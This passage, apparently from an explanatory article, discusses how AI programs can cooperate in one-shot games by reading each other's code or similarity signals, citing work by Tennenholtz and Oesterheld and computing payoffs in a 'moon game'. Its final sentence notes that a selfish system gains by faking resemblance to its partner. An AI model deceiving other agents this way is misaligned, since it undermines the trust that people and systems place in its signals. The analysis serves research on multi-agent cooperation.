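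On the other hand, AI systems can get information about each other that people can't. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In phase 2 of the moon game, for example, a program could play A if the other program is identical to itself, and B otherwise. Two copies of this program get 102 each. Anyone who replaces one copy with a different program gets at most 2, so neither side gains by switching.

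Programs may be able to cooperate without access to each other's code. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2023 that the same cooperative outcomes are possible when two players are told only a single number measuring how similar they are. In their experiments, simple machine-learning systems learned to cooperate this way.

Similarity can also matter without any such rule. Suppose an AI system in phase 2 assigns probability *q* to its partner making the same choice as it does, and treats its own choice as evidence about the partner's. Its expected payoff is then 1 + 101*q* from A and 103 − 101*q* from B, so it plays A if *q* is above 50.5 per cent. In phase 1, it plays B if *q* is above 51.5 per cent. A system that considers only what its choice causes would defect even against an exact copy of itself.

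Learning about each other can therefore help or harm such systems. If two systems that reason from similarity know the phase and discover that they are copies, their average payoff in the moon game rises from 3 to 100. If they had cooperated because they wrongly believed they were alike, learning the truth lowers that payoff from 100 to 3. A selfish system also gains by pretending to resemble its partner, so a signal of similarity supports cooperation only if it is hard to fake.
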